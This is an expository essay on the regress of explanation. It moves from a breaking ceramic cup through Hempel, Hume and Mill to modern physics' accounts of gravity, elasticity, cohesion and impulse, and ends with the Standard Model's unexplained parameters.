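# Must explanation end in something unexplained? Ultimate principles in science and in the study of neural networks

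## What an explanation does, and why each one raises a further question

An explanation tells us why a particular thing happened, or why things of a certain kind regularly happen. A doctor explains a fever by an infection, and an astronomer explains the tides by the pull of the moon and the sun. Each answer introduces something new, which we can then ask to have explained as well. Philosophers call the resulting series of questions the why-regress, or the regress of explanation. They disagree about whether it has to stop at something that has no explanation, and about how serious a problem that would be. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that even the best natural science only postpones our ignorance, because it traces events to a few principles that it cannot explain.

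The problem arises today in research on artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. A network is made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Engineers can read all of these numbers, but researchers still dispute which parts of a network explain its behaviour and how much of that behaviour their explanations cover.

### A broken cup

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, gave the parts of an explanation the names that philosophers still use. The *explanandum* is the sentence that describes the phenomenon to be explained, and the *explanans* is the set of sentences that account for it. Philosophers also use the two words more loosely for the facts that these sentences describe, which is harmless for most purposes.

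Suppose that a ceramic cup falls on a stone floor and breaks.

| Explanandum | Explanans |
|---|---|
| Why did the cup break? | The impact put the ceramic under stress, and a small crack already in it ran right through. |
| Why did the crack run on? | Stress gathered at the tip of the crack, and the atoms there could not slide past one another to relieve it. |
| Why could the atoms not slide? | Positive and negative ions alternate in the material. A sliding row would bring like charges face to face, and like charges repel. |
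| Why do like charges repel? | Materials scientists take this over from physics. |

The explanation in each row becomes the thing to be explained in the next. The first answer comes from the theory of fracture, which Suo (2016) sets out for engineering students in *The Griffith Paper*. The material already contains flaws, and the stress at the tip of a flaw breaks the bonds between atoms one after another, like a zipper opening. For the second answer, Penn State's *So Why are Ceramics Brittle?* contrasts ceramics with metals. In a metal, rows of atoms slip, the tip of the crack goes blunt, and the crack can stop there. Penn State's *What is a Brittle Material?* gives the third answer, about ions.

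That third answer fits an ordinary cup better than it fits ceramics in general. The American Ceramic Society's *Deform to perform* describes a growing number of ceramics, mostly single crystals, that deform at room temperature, including strontium titanate. So the claim "atoms in a ceramic cannot slide" has exceptions, but it still seems to explain the cup well.

The chain stops at the repulsion between like charges, which is its *terminal*. The repulsion is also a *primitive* of materials science, something that materials scientists use in their explanations without explaining it.

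### What a single step consists in

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that an explanans explains its explanandum by logically entailing it. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then shoots up. Some sentences in the explanans state conditions, namely that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that someone has put it in hot water. Others state laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and widens, so the mercury sinks; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. Anyone who had these sentences could have deduced the drop and the rise in advance. Philosophers call this account the deductive-nomological model (from *nomos*, Greek for law). It requires that the explanans be true and testable, that the explanandum follow from it, and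 that the deduction need at least one law.

The regress follows from the model itself. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that one can ask "why?" about a law as well as about an event, and they answer by deducing the law from a wider one. For example, Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. One can then ask why Newton's laws hold, or why the earth has that mass.

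The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that an explanation need not include a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts his example, in which an inkwell tips over because someone's knee hit the desk. Nobody who accepts this explanation could state a law about knees and inkwells. Hempel replied that using the word "caused" tacitly claims that some such law exists, and that without that claim the sentence would only report one event after another. *Breaking the explanatory circle* (Hicks, 2020) moves further from Hempel's position, arguing that causes fully explain events and that laws belong to a separate explanation of why those causes explain them.

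Lipton, in *What Good Is an Explanation?*, also prefers a causal account, in which explaining something means giving information about what caused it. One case shows why deduction alone looks insufficient. Light from a galaxy that is moving away from us shifts towards the red. A law connects the shift with the galaxy's speed, and an astronomer can use it to deduce either from the other. Both deductions depend on the law, but the motion explains the shift and the shift does not explain the motion. The causal account gets this right, since causes produce their effects and not the reverse. But it has gaps, which Lipton admits. If someone throws a bundle of sticks spinning into the air, at any given moment more of them will be near the horizontal than near the vertical, because there are more ways for a stick to be horizontal. This is a good explanation, but the geometrical fact it relies on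 is not a cause.

On a third account, to explain a phenomenon is to describe the mechanism that produces it, meaning the parts and activities involved and how they are organised. For the cup, the parts are atoms and the bonds between them, and the activity is the one Suo compares to a zipper. Describing the mechanism shows how the impact led to the break, which the statement "the impact caused the break" leaves out.

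The regress arises on all of these accounts, because on each of them the explanans contains something about which one can ask why. The accounts differ in what an end to the regress would look like. A chain of deductions would end in a law that follows from no wider law (or in conditions that follow from nothing earlier), a chain of causes in something uncaused, and a chain of mechanisms in parts that have no working parts inside them.

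### Reduction

The steps in the table lead from a cup to its atoms, and philosophers often describe progress of this sort as *reduction*: explaining the laws or behaviour of a whole by the laws and arrangement of its parts. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the definition from which most later discussion starts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel counted one theory as reduced to another when the laws of the first follow logically from the second, if necessary with the help of *bridge principles*. These connect the vocabularies of the two theories. Without them no deduction could get from sentences about molecules to sentences about temperature, a word that does not occur in mechanics. For an idealised gas the reduction takes two lines:

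1. From the mechanics of molecules: pressure × volume = ⅔ × the total kinetic energy of the molecules.
2. Bridge principle: temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of a molecule.

It follows that, for a fixed quantity of gas, pressure times volume is proportional to temperature. This is the gas law that experimenters had found without knowing about molecules.

As with the first line, we can ask why the second is true, that is, why temperature should go with kinetic energy. Nagel allowed that a bridge principle might state a connection of meaning, a convention, or an empirical fact. If it states an empirical fact about two different properties, that fact needs an explanation like any other, and the reduction has assumed something it does not explain. If the temperature of a gas is identical to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, there is only one property and no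 agreement to explain, though we can still ask for evidence that they are identical.

### Unexplained, inexplicable and in need of no explanation

People say "there is no explanation for that" in at least four different situations, and arguments about ultimate principles easily go wrong when people confuse these situations.

Often an explanation exists but nobody has found it yet, as with the gas law before the kinetic theory of gases. An explanation may also exist that human beings are unable to grasp. Some philosophers, known as mysterians, believe that something in the nature of the brain accounts for consciousness, but that our minds are not equipped to understand what. Vintiadis (2018), in *There is Nothing (Really) Wrong with Emergent Brute Facts*, calls the facts in both cases *epistemically* brute, because the limitation is ours. The term goes back to Barnes, in *Explaining Brute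 Facts*.

In the third situation, the fact is *ontologically* brute, meaning it has no explanation at all, for us or for any possible being. Vintiadis offers the existence of the universe and the values of the fundamental physical constants as candidates. The plain phrase *brute fact* is best kept for facts of this kind. Their existence is disputed, since under the *principle of sufficient reason* every fact has an explanation.

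Finally, some questions call for no explanation because they rest on a misunderstanding. Someone who asks why all bachelors are unmarried only needs to learn what the word "bachelor" means. By contrast, if the strength of gravity is a brute fact, it makes sense to ask why gravity has that strength, but there is no answer. A familiar fact may still call for explanation. Lipton observes that most people never wonder why the moon always shows us the same face, perhaps because they suppose that it does not spin. In fact it spins once per orbit, and once people know this, the match between the two periods looks surprising.

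The first three situations are hard to tell apart in practice, because a researcher who has searched and found nothing would be in the same position in all of them. *Epistemological* arguments against brute facts rely on this difficulty. *An epistemological challenge to ontological bruteness* (2021) grants that brute facts are possible but argues that it is never reasonable to believe that an unexplained fact is brute. That may be too strong, since a theory could be so successful, and leave so little unexplained, that its basic law became a fair candidate. But repeatedly failing to explain a fact, even over a long time, is not enough to show that it is brute.

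### Where a field stops, and where everything might stop

For a materials scientist, the chain of explanations about the cup ends at the repulsion of like charges, but a physicist can take it further. This is a *relative terminal*, a point where explanation stops for one field but another may continue. Only an *absolute terminal*, a point past which there is nothing more for anyone to find, would involve a brute fact.

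The theory of fracture contains a very clean example of a relative terminal. Glass breaks under far less stress than the bonds between its atoms should withstand, and Griffith (1920), in *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids*, explained why without following the atoms at the tip of the crack. Griffith compared energies. When a crack lengthens, the surrounding material relaxes and gives up elastic energy, but the new surfaces cost energy to make. For a thin sheet under stress σ, with a crack of length 2*a*, the crack changes the total energy per unit of thickness by

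4γ*a* − πσ²*a*²/*E*,

where γ is the energy needed to make a unit area of surface and *E* measures the stiffness of the material. The crack runs once growing further lowers this total, which happens when the stress exceeds √(2γ*E*/π*a*). Longer cracks should therefore need less stress, in a definite proportion. In the data that Suo reproduces from Griffith's experiments, the cracks range from 3.8 to 22.6 millimetres and the breaking stress falls from 6.0 to 2.5 megapascals, while the stress multiplied by the square root of *a* stays nearly constant, as it should.

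In this theory γ is a primitive. Griffith treated it as "a constant of the material" and did not derive it. But γ can itself be explained by atoms and their bonds. Atoms at a surface have a different set of neighbours from atoms inside, and Suo notes that surface energy rises and falls with the strength of the bonds in the substance. Engineers mostly do without this deeper account. Researchers have pursued atom-by-atom simulations of fracture, but engineers have not widely adopted them. A field may stop at one explanation because a deeper one would add little to its members' understanding of what they want to explain.

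### Explaining something and giving grounds for it

Griffith's γ also shows that a quantity can lack an explanation and still have good evidence behind it. To find the surface tension of glass, Griffith hung small weights on glass fibres in a furnace, waited until the sag was steady, calculated the tension from the angle, and extrapolated from high temperatures to ordinary ones. These measurements were evidence for the value of γ, but they didn't explain why γ has that value.

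Asking why something is true is easy to confuse with asking why we should believe it, since "why?" can mean either. Lipton gives the example of a trustworthy computer adviser who tells you that your hard disc is badly fragmented. You then have an excellent reason to believe it, but no idea why it happened. Each question starts a regress. The regress of justification leads from a belief to the evidence for it, and then to the grounds for trusting that evidence, while the regress of explanation leads from a fact to whatever makes it so. The two can run in opposite directions. A galaxy's motion explains the red shift of its light, and the red shift may be an essential part of the astronomer's evidence that the galaxy is moving. If explaining were the same as justifying, this good explanation would be viciously circular.

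So a chain of explanations can reach something unexplained without anyone having accepted it on faith. This leaves open whether a chain must reach such a point, or could go on for ever or loop back on itself, and whether the unexplained point weakens the explanations that depend on it. Lipton thinks it does not. For example, the match between the moon's spin and its orbit explains why we see only one face of the moon, even to a person who cannot say why the two match. Shaffer (2020) sets out the opposing argument that only what already has an explanation can explain anything else, so each explanation needs another before it.

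Knowing that like charges repel would not be enough to understand why a ceramic cup breaks when it falls, even if no deeper principle explained the repulsion. Like charges repel in the same way in a steel mug, which survives the same fall.

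## Hume's argument that science only pushes ignorance back

In Hume's day the explanation of why a cup breaks would have ended sooner, because nobody knew about ions. Scientists knew that the parts of a solid body hold together, more firmly in some bodies than in others, and called this cohesion. Hume thought cohesion was probably one of the last principles anyone would reach.

Hume gives his reasons in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of a book he published in 1748. He begins by asking how we know about anything we are neither seeing nor remembering. A man may believe that his friend is in France because he has a letter from him, which he takes to be an effect of the friend's being there. Hume thinks we reach all such beliefs by reasoning about cause and effect, so he then asks how we know what causes what.

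1. An effect is a different event from its cause. When one billiard ball strikes another, the motion of the first ball is one event and the motion of the second is another.
2. Someone who knew only the cause could therefore imagine many different things following it, without contradiction. However carefully this person examined the cause, reason alone would not pick out the thing that actually follows.
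3. So we learn about causes from experience, by finding that events of one kind regularly follow events of another kind.
4. By comparing their experiences, scientists can trace many particular effects to a few general causes.
5. Nobody can discover the causes of those general causes.
6. The general causes at which we shall stop are probably "Elasticity, gravity, cohesion of parts, communication of motion by impulse".

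Elasticity is the tendency of a body to spring back into shape, and impulse is the push a moving body gives to whatever it hits. Hume concludes that even the most perfect natural philosophy (now called natural science) "only staves off our ignorance a little longer". He does not mean this as a complaint about scientists, since he says we should think ourselves happy enough if we can trace events to principles such as elasticity and impulse, or near to them.

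Many readers will balk at step 2 because it seems obvious that a struck ball must move, a feeling Hume attributes to habit. Two smooth slabs of marble resist being pulled straight apart but slide easily sideways, and nobody supposes they could have worked this out without trying it. Collisions seem different only because we have watched them since infancy. A person who had never seen one could just as well expect both balls to stop dead, or the first to bounce straight back or fly off at an angle.

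### Two claims in one paragraph

Hume's paragraph about ultimate causes makes two claims. The *stopping claim* is that inquiry will stop at a short list of principles, probably the four that Hume names. The *experience claim* is that no cause reveals its effect to reason, so we would know even a truly final principle only by experience. Hume opens the paragraph with "Hence", as though the limits of science followed from his example of the billiard balls, but the example supports only the experience claim.

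Suppose the stopping claim is false. A physicist might explain the communication of motion by elasticity, since billiard balls squash slightly where they touch and then spring apart. The physicist might then explain elasticity by forces between particles. Physicists after Hume did go far beyond his list. But in each of these explanations, one event follows another, and someone could have imagined a different result, such as the particles drawing closer when squeezed. However long the chain grew, the same would be true of its last principle, so we would have to learn it by observation.

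The stopping claim could also be true even if the experience claim were false. Perhaps people will never discover the principle that explains gravity, because they lack the instruments, but would find it self-evident if they did. This scenario involves no contradiction, so neither claim depends on the other.

Hume gives much less support for the stopping claim. If scientists learned of gravity by comparing experiences, they might learn of a cause of gravity in the same way, even though reason cannot foresee it. Hume himself writes "probably" when he gives the list. He is more cautious still elsewhere in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, where he allows that later generations may make discoveries unknown to earlier ones. He even says that if all the learned had searched in vain for several ages, it might still be rash to conclude that a subject was beyond human understanding, and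 by that standard the stopping claim is a guess about the future of physics.

The experience claim is harder to resist, although mathematical physics seems at first to refute it. Take two equal and perfectly elastic balls on a single line, one moving at speed *v* towards the other, which is at rest. Write *u*₁ and *u*₂ for their velocities after the collision. If the collision preserves the total momentum and the total energy of motion, then

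*u*₁ + *u*₂ = *v* and *u*₁² + *u*₂² = *v*².

Squaring the first equation and subtracting the second gives 2*u*₁*u*₂ = 0, so one of the balls must be at rest afterwards. The first ball cannot pass through the second, so the first stops and the second moves off at speed *v*. This rules out Hume's other outcomes. If both balls stopped, for example, momentum would not be conserved.

The deduction began from two conservation laws, and one can deny either without contradiction, so reason alone has not found the effect in the cause. Hume anticipated this kind of deduction. When we apply mathematics to nature, he says, we always assume certain laws and work out what they imply in particular cases. His example is a law very close to the one about momentum, that the force of a moving body depends on its "solid contents" and its velocity together. Geometry helps an engineer use this law to design a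 machine, but nobody could have discovered the law by geometry alone. Hempel and Oppenheim's deductions also need a law, and Hume asks how we come to know it.

A better objection is that what people can imagine is a poor guide to what is possible. If the temperature of a gas is identical to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, then a hot gas with motionless molecules is impossible, yet people could imagine one without noticing anything wrong. Perhaps someone who fully understood what a solid ball is would likewise see that the second ball has to move. This counts against inferring that the balls could have behaved differently just because we can imagine them doing so. The objection is weaker against the experience claim, which is about how we find things out, since nobody discovered what temperature is by reflecting on the idea of heat.

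So if there is a final principle, someone could probably understand it fully and still sensibly ask why it holds, which isn't possible with a truth like "bachelors are unmarried."

### Newton and the cause of gravity

Isaac Newton had already relied on a principle he could not explain. His law of gravity gives the strength of the attraction between bodies but not its cause. In the General Scholium, an essay he added to the end of his *Principia* in 1713, Newton admitted that he had not found the cause and declined to make one up, writing *hypotheses non fingo*, "I feign no hypotheses".

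Newton refused to guess at the cause of gravity, but unlike Hume he did not rule out finding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Newtonianism and Anti-Newtonianism* (2007), Newton regarded the cause as a question open to further research, and the General Scholium ends by promising a programme of work on the inner nature of matter. Hume knew about Newton's hopes, and mentions in a footnote in the *Enquiry* that Newton had tried to explain attraction by a very fine fluid, the ether, while insisting that this was a mere hypothesis until someone had done more experiments.

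Hume drew the line more firmly in the introduction to his first book, *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He urged philosophers to explain as much as they could from the fewest and simplest causes, but to reject any theory that claimed to have found the ultimate qualities of human nature, since no science can go beyond experience. He meant this to apply to his own "science of man", on which he thought all the other sciences partly depended, because people pursue them with human faculties. He followed the same rule in the *Enquiry*, where he argues that we expect flames to be hot because of custom, the habit of expecting whatever has usually followed in the past. He says that perhaps we cannot find the cause of custom, and must be content with it as the last principle we can give for our reasoning from experience.

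Robert Boyle and other supporters of the *mechanical philosophy* hoped to explain natural events by particles of matter pushing against one another. Newton's gravity did not fit this plan, since the earth attracts the moon but nothing seems to push the moon towards it. In the last volume of his *History of England*, Hume wrote that Newton had thereby returned the ultimate secrets of nature to "that obscurity, in which they ever did and ever will remain" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

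Here Hume drops the "probably" from his claim that explanation stops, but the evidence doesn't justify the added certainty. The failure of one programme of explanation, even a popular one, is weak evidence that every later programme will fail.

The verdict also seems inconsistent with Hume's billiard-ball example. It suggests that nature would have been less obscure if Boyle had been right and everything had come down to pushes. The encyclopedia infers that Hume tacitly accepted the mechanists' belief that only mechanical explanations could make nature intelligible. But one billiard ball striking another is a push, so by Hume's own argument a complete mechanical physics would have rested on a principle that we knew only by experience, just as a physics of attraction does. That argument doesn't depend on Newton's success.

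### Did Hume believe in hidden powers?

When Hume writes about secrets and ignorance, he seems to assume that there is something for us to be ignorant of. His readers disagree about whether he believed this. On the older reading, Hume held that causation in the objects themselves is only regular succession, meaning that events of one kind always follow events of another kind and nothing further makes them do so. In the 1980s, John Wright and Galen Strawson argued that Hume believed in real powers that produce the regularities, and denied only that we can know what these powers are. Scholars call this the "New Hume" debate.

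Many passages in the *Enquiry* support the newer reading. Hume says that nature "conceals from us those powers and principles" on which the influence of objects entirely depends. In the next section he says that we are ignorant of the powers and forces "on which this regular course and succession of objects totally depends". It would be strange to say that the regular course of events depended on something else if there were nothing else. When Hume defines a cause, he apologises that his definitions draw on things "foreign to the cause", and that we can find no better definition that would point out what in the cause connects it with its effect. This apology makes sense if Hume thought that something in the cause did connect them.

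Defenders of the older reading can start from those same definitions, neither of which mentions a power. On one, a cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. On the other, it is an object followed by another, and its appearance always leads the mind to think of that other. Shortly before giving these definitions, Hume writes that events "seem conjoined, but never connected", and that when we call two things connected, we mean only that they have become connected in our thought. In a footnote to a later section, he says more bluntly of regular succession that "this constancy forms the very essence of necessity".

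The newer reading emphasises "seem" in "seem conjoined", because Hume is describing what we can observe, and something may be there that we cannot. Against this reading, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Hume attached a note to the passage about concealed powers, referring readers to his later section on power for the exact meaning of the word. It also suggests that Hume adopts the idea of hidden powers, which many philosophers of his time accepted, in order to argue that it would not help them. Even if bread nourishes us by a secret power, we have only ever perceived its colour, weight and texture, and these give us no proof that the next loaf has the same power.

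Some of the secrets are also fairly ordinary. Hume says that rhubarb does not always work as a purge, and that scientists attribute these failures to hidden causes in the structure of its parts. A chemist might find such causes, and they would be further regularities on a smaller scale. Passages like this fit either reading, but the passage in which the whole course of nature depends on unknown forces is harder to fit with the older one.

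Much of the disagreement is about whether, on Hume's principles, someone can believe in a thing without any idea of what it is like. Hume held that every idea copies an earlier sensation or feeling. We have no sensation of a power passing from one ball to the other, so we have no idea of such a power, and it is hard to see what believing in it would mean. Those who favour hidden powers can answer that we may still refer to a thing by its role, as a detective refers to "whoever did this" without knowing who it was. Hume gives this answer some support in a footnote, where he says that we use the word "power" for the unknown circumstance in an object that fixes the size of its effect. His wording seems to favour the newer reading and his theory of ideas the older one, and he may never have fully reconciled the two.

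The answer affects how Hume thought explanation ends. If hidden powers produce the regularities, then the last laws we reach have an explanation that humans cannot grasp, and they would be brute only in Vintiadis's epistemic sense. If there are only regularities, the last of them may have no explanation, and "ignorance" is a misleading word, since there would be nothing more to know. The experience claim is the same on either reading.

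### Mill on how many ultimate laws there must be

In the next century, the English philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill had little hope that explanation could get behind the regularities we observe. Liberty Fund's *Mill's System of Logic* quotes his opinion that the hidden causes of what we experience are "radically inaccessible to the human faculties". In Mill's view, explaining a law of nature by a wider law only replaces one mystery with another. We may feel that it does more, because the wider law is often more familiar. When Newton deduced the motions of the planets from gravity, he connected them with the familiar fact that things fall, but he did not make it any clearer why things fall.

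On this view, scientists do reduce the number of separate laws. Mill, in *A System of Logic*, calls a law *derivative* if it follows from more general laws and *ultimate* if it does not. He admits that we cannot be sure any law we now know is ultimate, though he takes it for granted that some laws must be. He argues that scientists could not continue this reduction until everything followed from a single law, because there must be at least as many ultimate laws as there are kinds of sensation or feeling that differ in quality, not just in degree.

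Mill's main example is colour. If scientists found a motion that always precedes and causes a sensation of white, he says, that would be a real advance, but it would not explain why this motion produces that sensation. Scientists might discover further links between the two, but the last link would still have to be a law that includes the sensation of white. Such a law could not follow from laws about motion alone, because those laws do not include that sensation. Nagel's reductions needed bridge principles for much the same reason. Mill applies the point to each colour separately, so laws about how red arises will not by themselves account for white. At best, scientists could find a single kind of cause for each distinguishable sensation.

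Motion is different, because motions vary in speed and duration, which are differences of degree. Even differences of direction disappear, so far as our sensations go, when we change our own position. So all motion might come from one kind of cause. Mill thinks this is why physics has had its greatest successes with motion, as when Newton brought falling bodies and planets under one law.

The argument's weakest point is its count of ultimate laws, which depends on a sharp line between quality and degree. Red shades into orange and orange into yellow by steps so small that each looks like a difference of degree, yet red and yellow look different in quality. If every shade we can tell apart needs its own ultimate law, there must be an enormous number of them, but one law may cover many shades. People with ordinary colour vision have three kinds of cone cell in the eye, and the colours they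 see can be arranged in a three-dimensional space. A single formula might then connect each combination of cone responses with a place in that space.

Mill could object that such a formula gives only a colour's position and leaves out how it looks. An example in Hume's *Enquiry* weakens this objection. Hume thought that a person who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade from its place between its neighbours. If so, the neighbouring shades determine how the missing one looks, and it does not seem to need a law of its own. Mill's argument is stronger when applied to different senses, because no series of small steps leads from the colour red to the smell of smoke.

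Mill also assumes that a sensation and its physical cause are two things, which need a law to connect them. Some philosophers think that a sensation of white is a certain state of the brain. If they are right, no law is needed to connect the two, just as none is needed to connect the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Mill appeals to consciousness, in which colour seems unlike anything else. But warmth does not feel like molecular motion either. Mill's defenders can reply that physicists could identify heat with motion only by leaving aside how heat feels, whereas with a sensation the feeling is what needs to be explained. Philosophers of mind still disagree about this, so Mill has not proved his lower limit.

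Even if the limit holds, it applies only to laws that connect the physical world with what we feel, so it doesn't restrict how far physicists can unify the laws of matter. Hume's four principles all concern how bodies move or resist being moved. Gravity and impulse set bodies in motion, elasticity returns them to their shape, and cohesion keeps their parts from separating. Mill's argument gives no reason to think that all four couldn't follow from a single law.

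## What became of Hume's four ultimate principles

Physicists have since explained all four principles that Hume expected to be the last. They trace gravity to the geometry of space and time, and the other three to the behaviour of electrons and atomic nuclei.

### Gravity

Newton's law gives the force with which two bodies attract each other. Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, has no such force. In it, mass affects the passage of time, so a clock near a heavy body runs slightly slower than one far away. Motion also slows a clock. Over any short stretch of its history, a body that nothing pushes takes the path on which a clock travelling with it would record the most time.

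A ball thrown into the air gains time by going up, where clocks run faster. If it went too high, it would have to move so fast that it lost more time than it gained. The familiar rise and fall is the path that gains the most time overall.

Newton's law follows when gravity is weak and bodies move much more slowly than light. For each second on a distant clock, a clock moving at speed *v* then records about

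1 + Φ/*c*² − *v*²/2*c*²

seconds. Here *c* is the speed of light, and Φ is a quantity that is zero far from all masses and negative near them. To make the total time as large as possible, the body must make the total of *v*²/2 − Φ as small as possible. This is a standard problem in mechanics, and its solution is that the body accelerates towards lower Φ, at a rate equal to the steepness of Φ. Einstein's field equation, which connects matter with geometry, gives Φ = −*GM*/*r* at a distance *r* from the centre of a round body of mass *M*. The steepness of this is *GM*/*r*², which is Newton's inverse-square law.

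The approximation is extremely good in everyday conditions because Φ/*c*² at the earth's surface is less than a billionth in size. Einstein's theory also explains why all bodies fall at the same rate. Newton's theory assumes that a body's mass fixes both how strongly gravity pulls it and how strongly it resists being moved, so the two effects cancel exactly. In Einstein's theory the mass of the falling body never enters the calculation.

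Physicists who explain gravity this way take the field equation and the value of *G* as given, but the field equation may not be the deepest principle. When physicists apply quantum mechanics to general relativity, they find that gravity comes in particles called gravitons, which have no mass and two units of spin. They can also show that any particle with these properties would have to produce the effects of general relativity. In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony* (1987), the physicist Steven Weinberg admitted that he had kept changing his mind for years about whether general relativity explains gravitons or the other way around.

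### Elasticity

Two atoms attract each other at moderate distances and repel each other when they are very close. Their energy *U* is therefore lowest at some separation *a*. Near its lowest point, a smooth curve looks like a parabola, so if the atoms move apart by a small extra distance *x*,

*U*(*a* + *x*) ≈ *U*(*a*) + ½*kx*², where *k* = *U*″(*a*).

*U*″ is the curvature of the energy. The force is minus the slope of the energy, or −*kx*, which is the law of a spring, so the further the atoms move apart, the harder they pull back. A solid whose atoms rest at such a minimum therefore springs back from any small enough distortion.

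We can estimate a metal's stiffness by treating its atoms as a cubic grid with spacing *a*, where a spring with constant *k* joins each pair of neighbours. Each area *a*² of cross-section has one spring, so stretching every spring by *x* takes a force per unit area of *kx*/*a*². The metal lengthens by the fraction *x*/*a*. The stiffness is the force per unit area divided by this fraction, which is *k*/*a*.

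Removing an atom from solid copper takes about 3.5 electronvolts (5.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). Each atom has twelve nearest neighbours and shares each bond with one of them, which makes six bonds per atom, each with an energy of about 9.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The atoms are 0.256 nanometres apart. Suppose the parabola rises by the energy of one bond when the atoms move apart by a quarter to a third of that distance. Then *k* is between 25 and 45 newtons per metre, and the stiffness is between 100 and 180 gigapascals, compared with a measured value of about 120.

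The method is too rough to expect such close agreement. The range of a quarter to a third is a guess, and copper's atoms are not in a simple cubic grid, although using the correct arrangement changes the result by less than a factor of two. The estimate also starts from a measured bond energy. Physicists can instead compute the whole energy curve from quantum mechanics, and for common metals the results are usually within ten or twenty per cent of the measured stiffness. So explaining elasticity depends on explaining why atoms hold together.

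### Cohesion

Atoms hold together because electrons and nuclei attract each other electrically. But if this were the whole story, an electron could keep falling towards a nucleus and release energy without limit. Quantum mechanics prevents this, because the more tightly something confines an electron, the more energy of motion the electron must have. For an electron of mass *m* and charge *e*, within a distance *r* of a hydrogen nucleus, the total energy is roughly

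*E*(*r*) ≈ ħ²/2*mr*² − *e*²/4πε₀*r*,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and ε₀ is a constant that sets the strength of electric forces. The first term is the cost of confinement and the second is the electric attraction. The cost grows faster as *r* shrinks, so the energy has a lowest point, at *r* ≈ 0.053 nanometres and *E* ≈ −13.6 electronvolts. It is partly luck that such a rough argument gives the right numbers, but a full solution of the quantum equations gives the same ones.

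When two atoms come close, an electron they share has more room, and both nuclei attract it. The shared arrangement can have less energy than the separate atoms, and the atoms then stay together. In copper, the atoms' outermost electrons spread through the whole metal. In a ceramic cup, many of the outermost electrons have moved from one kind of atom to another, leaving the alternating ions that make the cup brittle.

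Physicists were confident of this explanation long before they could work it out in detail. Weinberg (2002), in *Can Science Explain Everything?*, recalls that in the 1920s many of them concluded that quantum mechanics and electric attraction explained all of chemistry, although they had deduced the properties of only the simplest molecule. They can now do this for fairly complicated organic molecules, though not for one as large as DNA. Weinberg thinks the explanation exists even if nobody can do the calculation, because the laws of physics require chemicals to behave as they do. So many of these calculations have since succeeded that a sceptic now has a weak case for calling this a mere promise, though the objection was reasonable in 1927.

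### Impulse

The deduction about two equal billiard balls assumed that a collision preserves total momentum and that the first ball can't pass through the second, and physicists can now explain both.

Suppose the energy of two bodies depends on the distance between them but not on where in space they are, so that it has the form *U*(*x*₂ − *x*₁). The force on each body is minus the rate at which *U* changes as that body moves, so the force on the first body is *U*′ and the force on the second is −*U*′. The forces are equal and opposite, so one body gains the momentum that the other loses. Momentum is conserved because the laws are the same everywhere in space.

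It is harder to explain why the balls do not pass through each other. Nearly all the mass of an atom is in its nucleus, which is tens of thousands of times narrower than the atom, and the atom as a whole has no electric charge. The explanation relies on the *exclusion principle*, which Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1925: no two electrons can be in the same quantum state. Where the balls touch, electrons in one ball cannot enter states that electrons in the other already fill. Squeezing the balls together therefore forces some electrons into higher-energy states, and the balls resist because this takes energy.

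It is harder to prove that matter in bulk takes up space. Every electron attracts every nucleus, so a big lump of matter might be more tightly bound, particle for particle, than a small one. If so, matter would shrink as it accumulated. Freeman Dyson and Andrew Lenard ruled this out in 1967 by proving that *N* electrons and their nuclei can never have an energy lower than −*CN*, for some constant *C*. Dyson also showed that without the exclusion principle, the lowest energy would fall at least as fast as −*N*^(7/5). Doubling the size of a lump would then multiply its binding energy by about 2.6 rather than 2, so merging two equal lumps would release energy. Dyson estimated that for two everyday objects, the energy released would be comparable to that of an atomic bomb.

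Dyson and Lenard's proof was long, and its value of *C* was far too large. In 1975 Elliott Lieb and Walter Thirring found a shorter proof with a realistic value. They showed that the exclusion principle forces the electrons' energy of motion per unit of volume to grow at least in proportion to ρ^(5/3), where ρ is the density of electrons. This let them compare real matter with a simpler model. The physicist Edward Teller had proved that atoms in this model never bind to one another, so its lowest energy is the total energy of the separate atoms, which grows in proportion to their number. With suitable constants in the model, the energy of real matter cannot fall below that total.

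The proofs leave out gravity and treat the electrons as moving much more slowly than light, which is reasonable for billiard balls but not for collapsing stars. They also assume the exclusion principle, which Pauli derived in 1940 from quantum mechanics and relativity for particles with the electron's kind of spin.

### What physicists now take as given

Electrons, the particles inside nuclei and the electric force all belong to the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. It contains *free parameters*, which are numbers that the theory leaves open and experimenters have to measure. The usual count is 19:

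| What the numbers describe | How many |
|---|---|
| Masses of the six quarks | 6 |
| Masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives | 3 |
| Strengths of the three forces in the model | 3 |
| How the quarks mix (three angles and a phase) | 4 |
| The Higgs field, which gives other particles their masses | 2 |
| An angle in the theory of the strong nuclear force, apparently zero | 1 |

Some physicists get different totals. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) gives "at least 18", because it leaves out the last number in the table. The table also treats neutrinos as massless, but experiments have shown that they have mass. *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe -- and Others* (2019) adds three neutrino masses, three mixing angles and a phase, for a total of 26. *Twenty-five Years of Lattice Gauge Theory* (2010) gets 28 by including two further phases, which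 matter only if neutrinos are their own antiparticles. Gravity needs at least one more number, since the Standard Model does not cover it. *Standard model physics from an algebra?* (2016) points out that the model does not explain dark matter or dark energy either.

Physicists have no accepted explanation of why there are three families of quarks, or why the rules of quantum mechanics and Einstein's field equation hold. They also have to take the early state of the universe largely as given.

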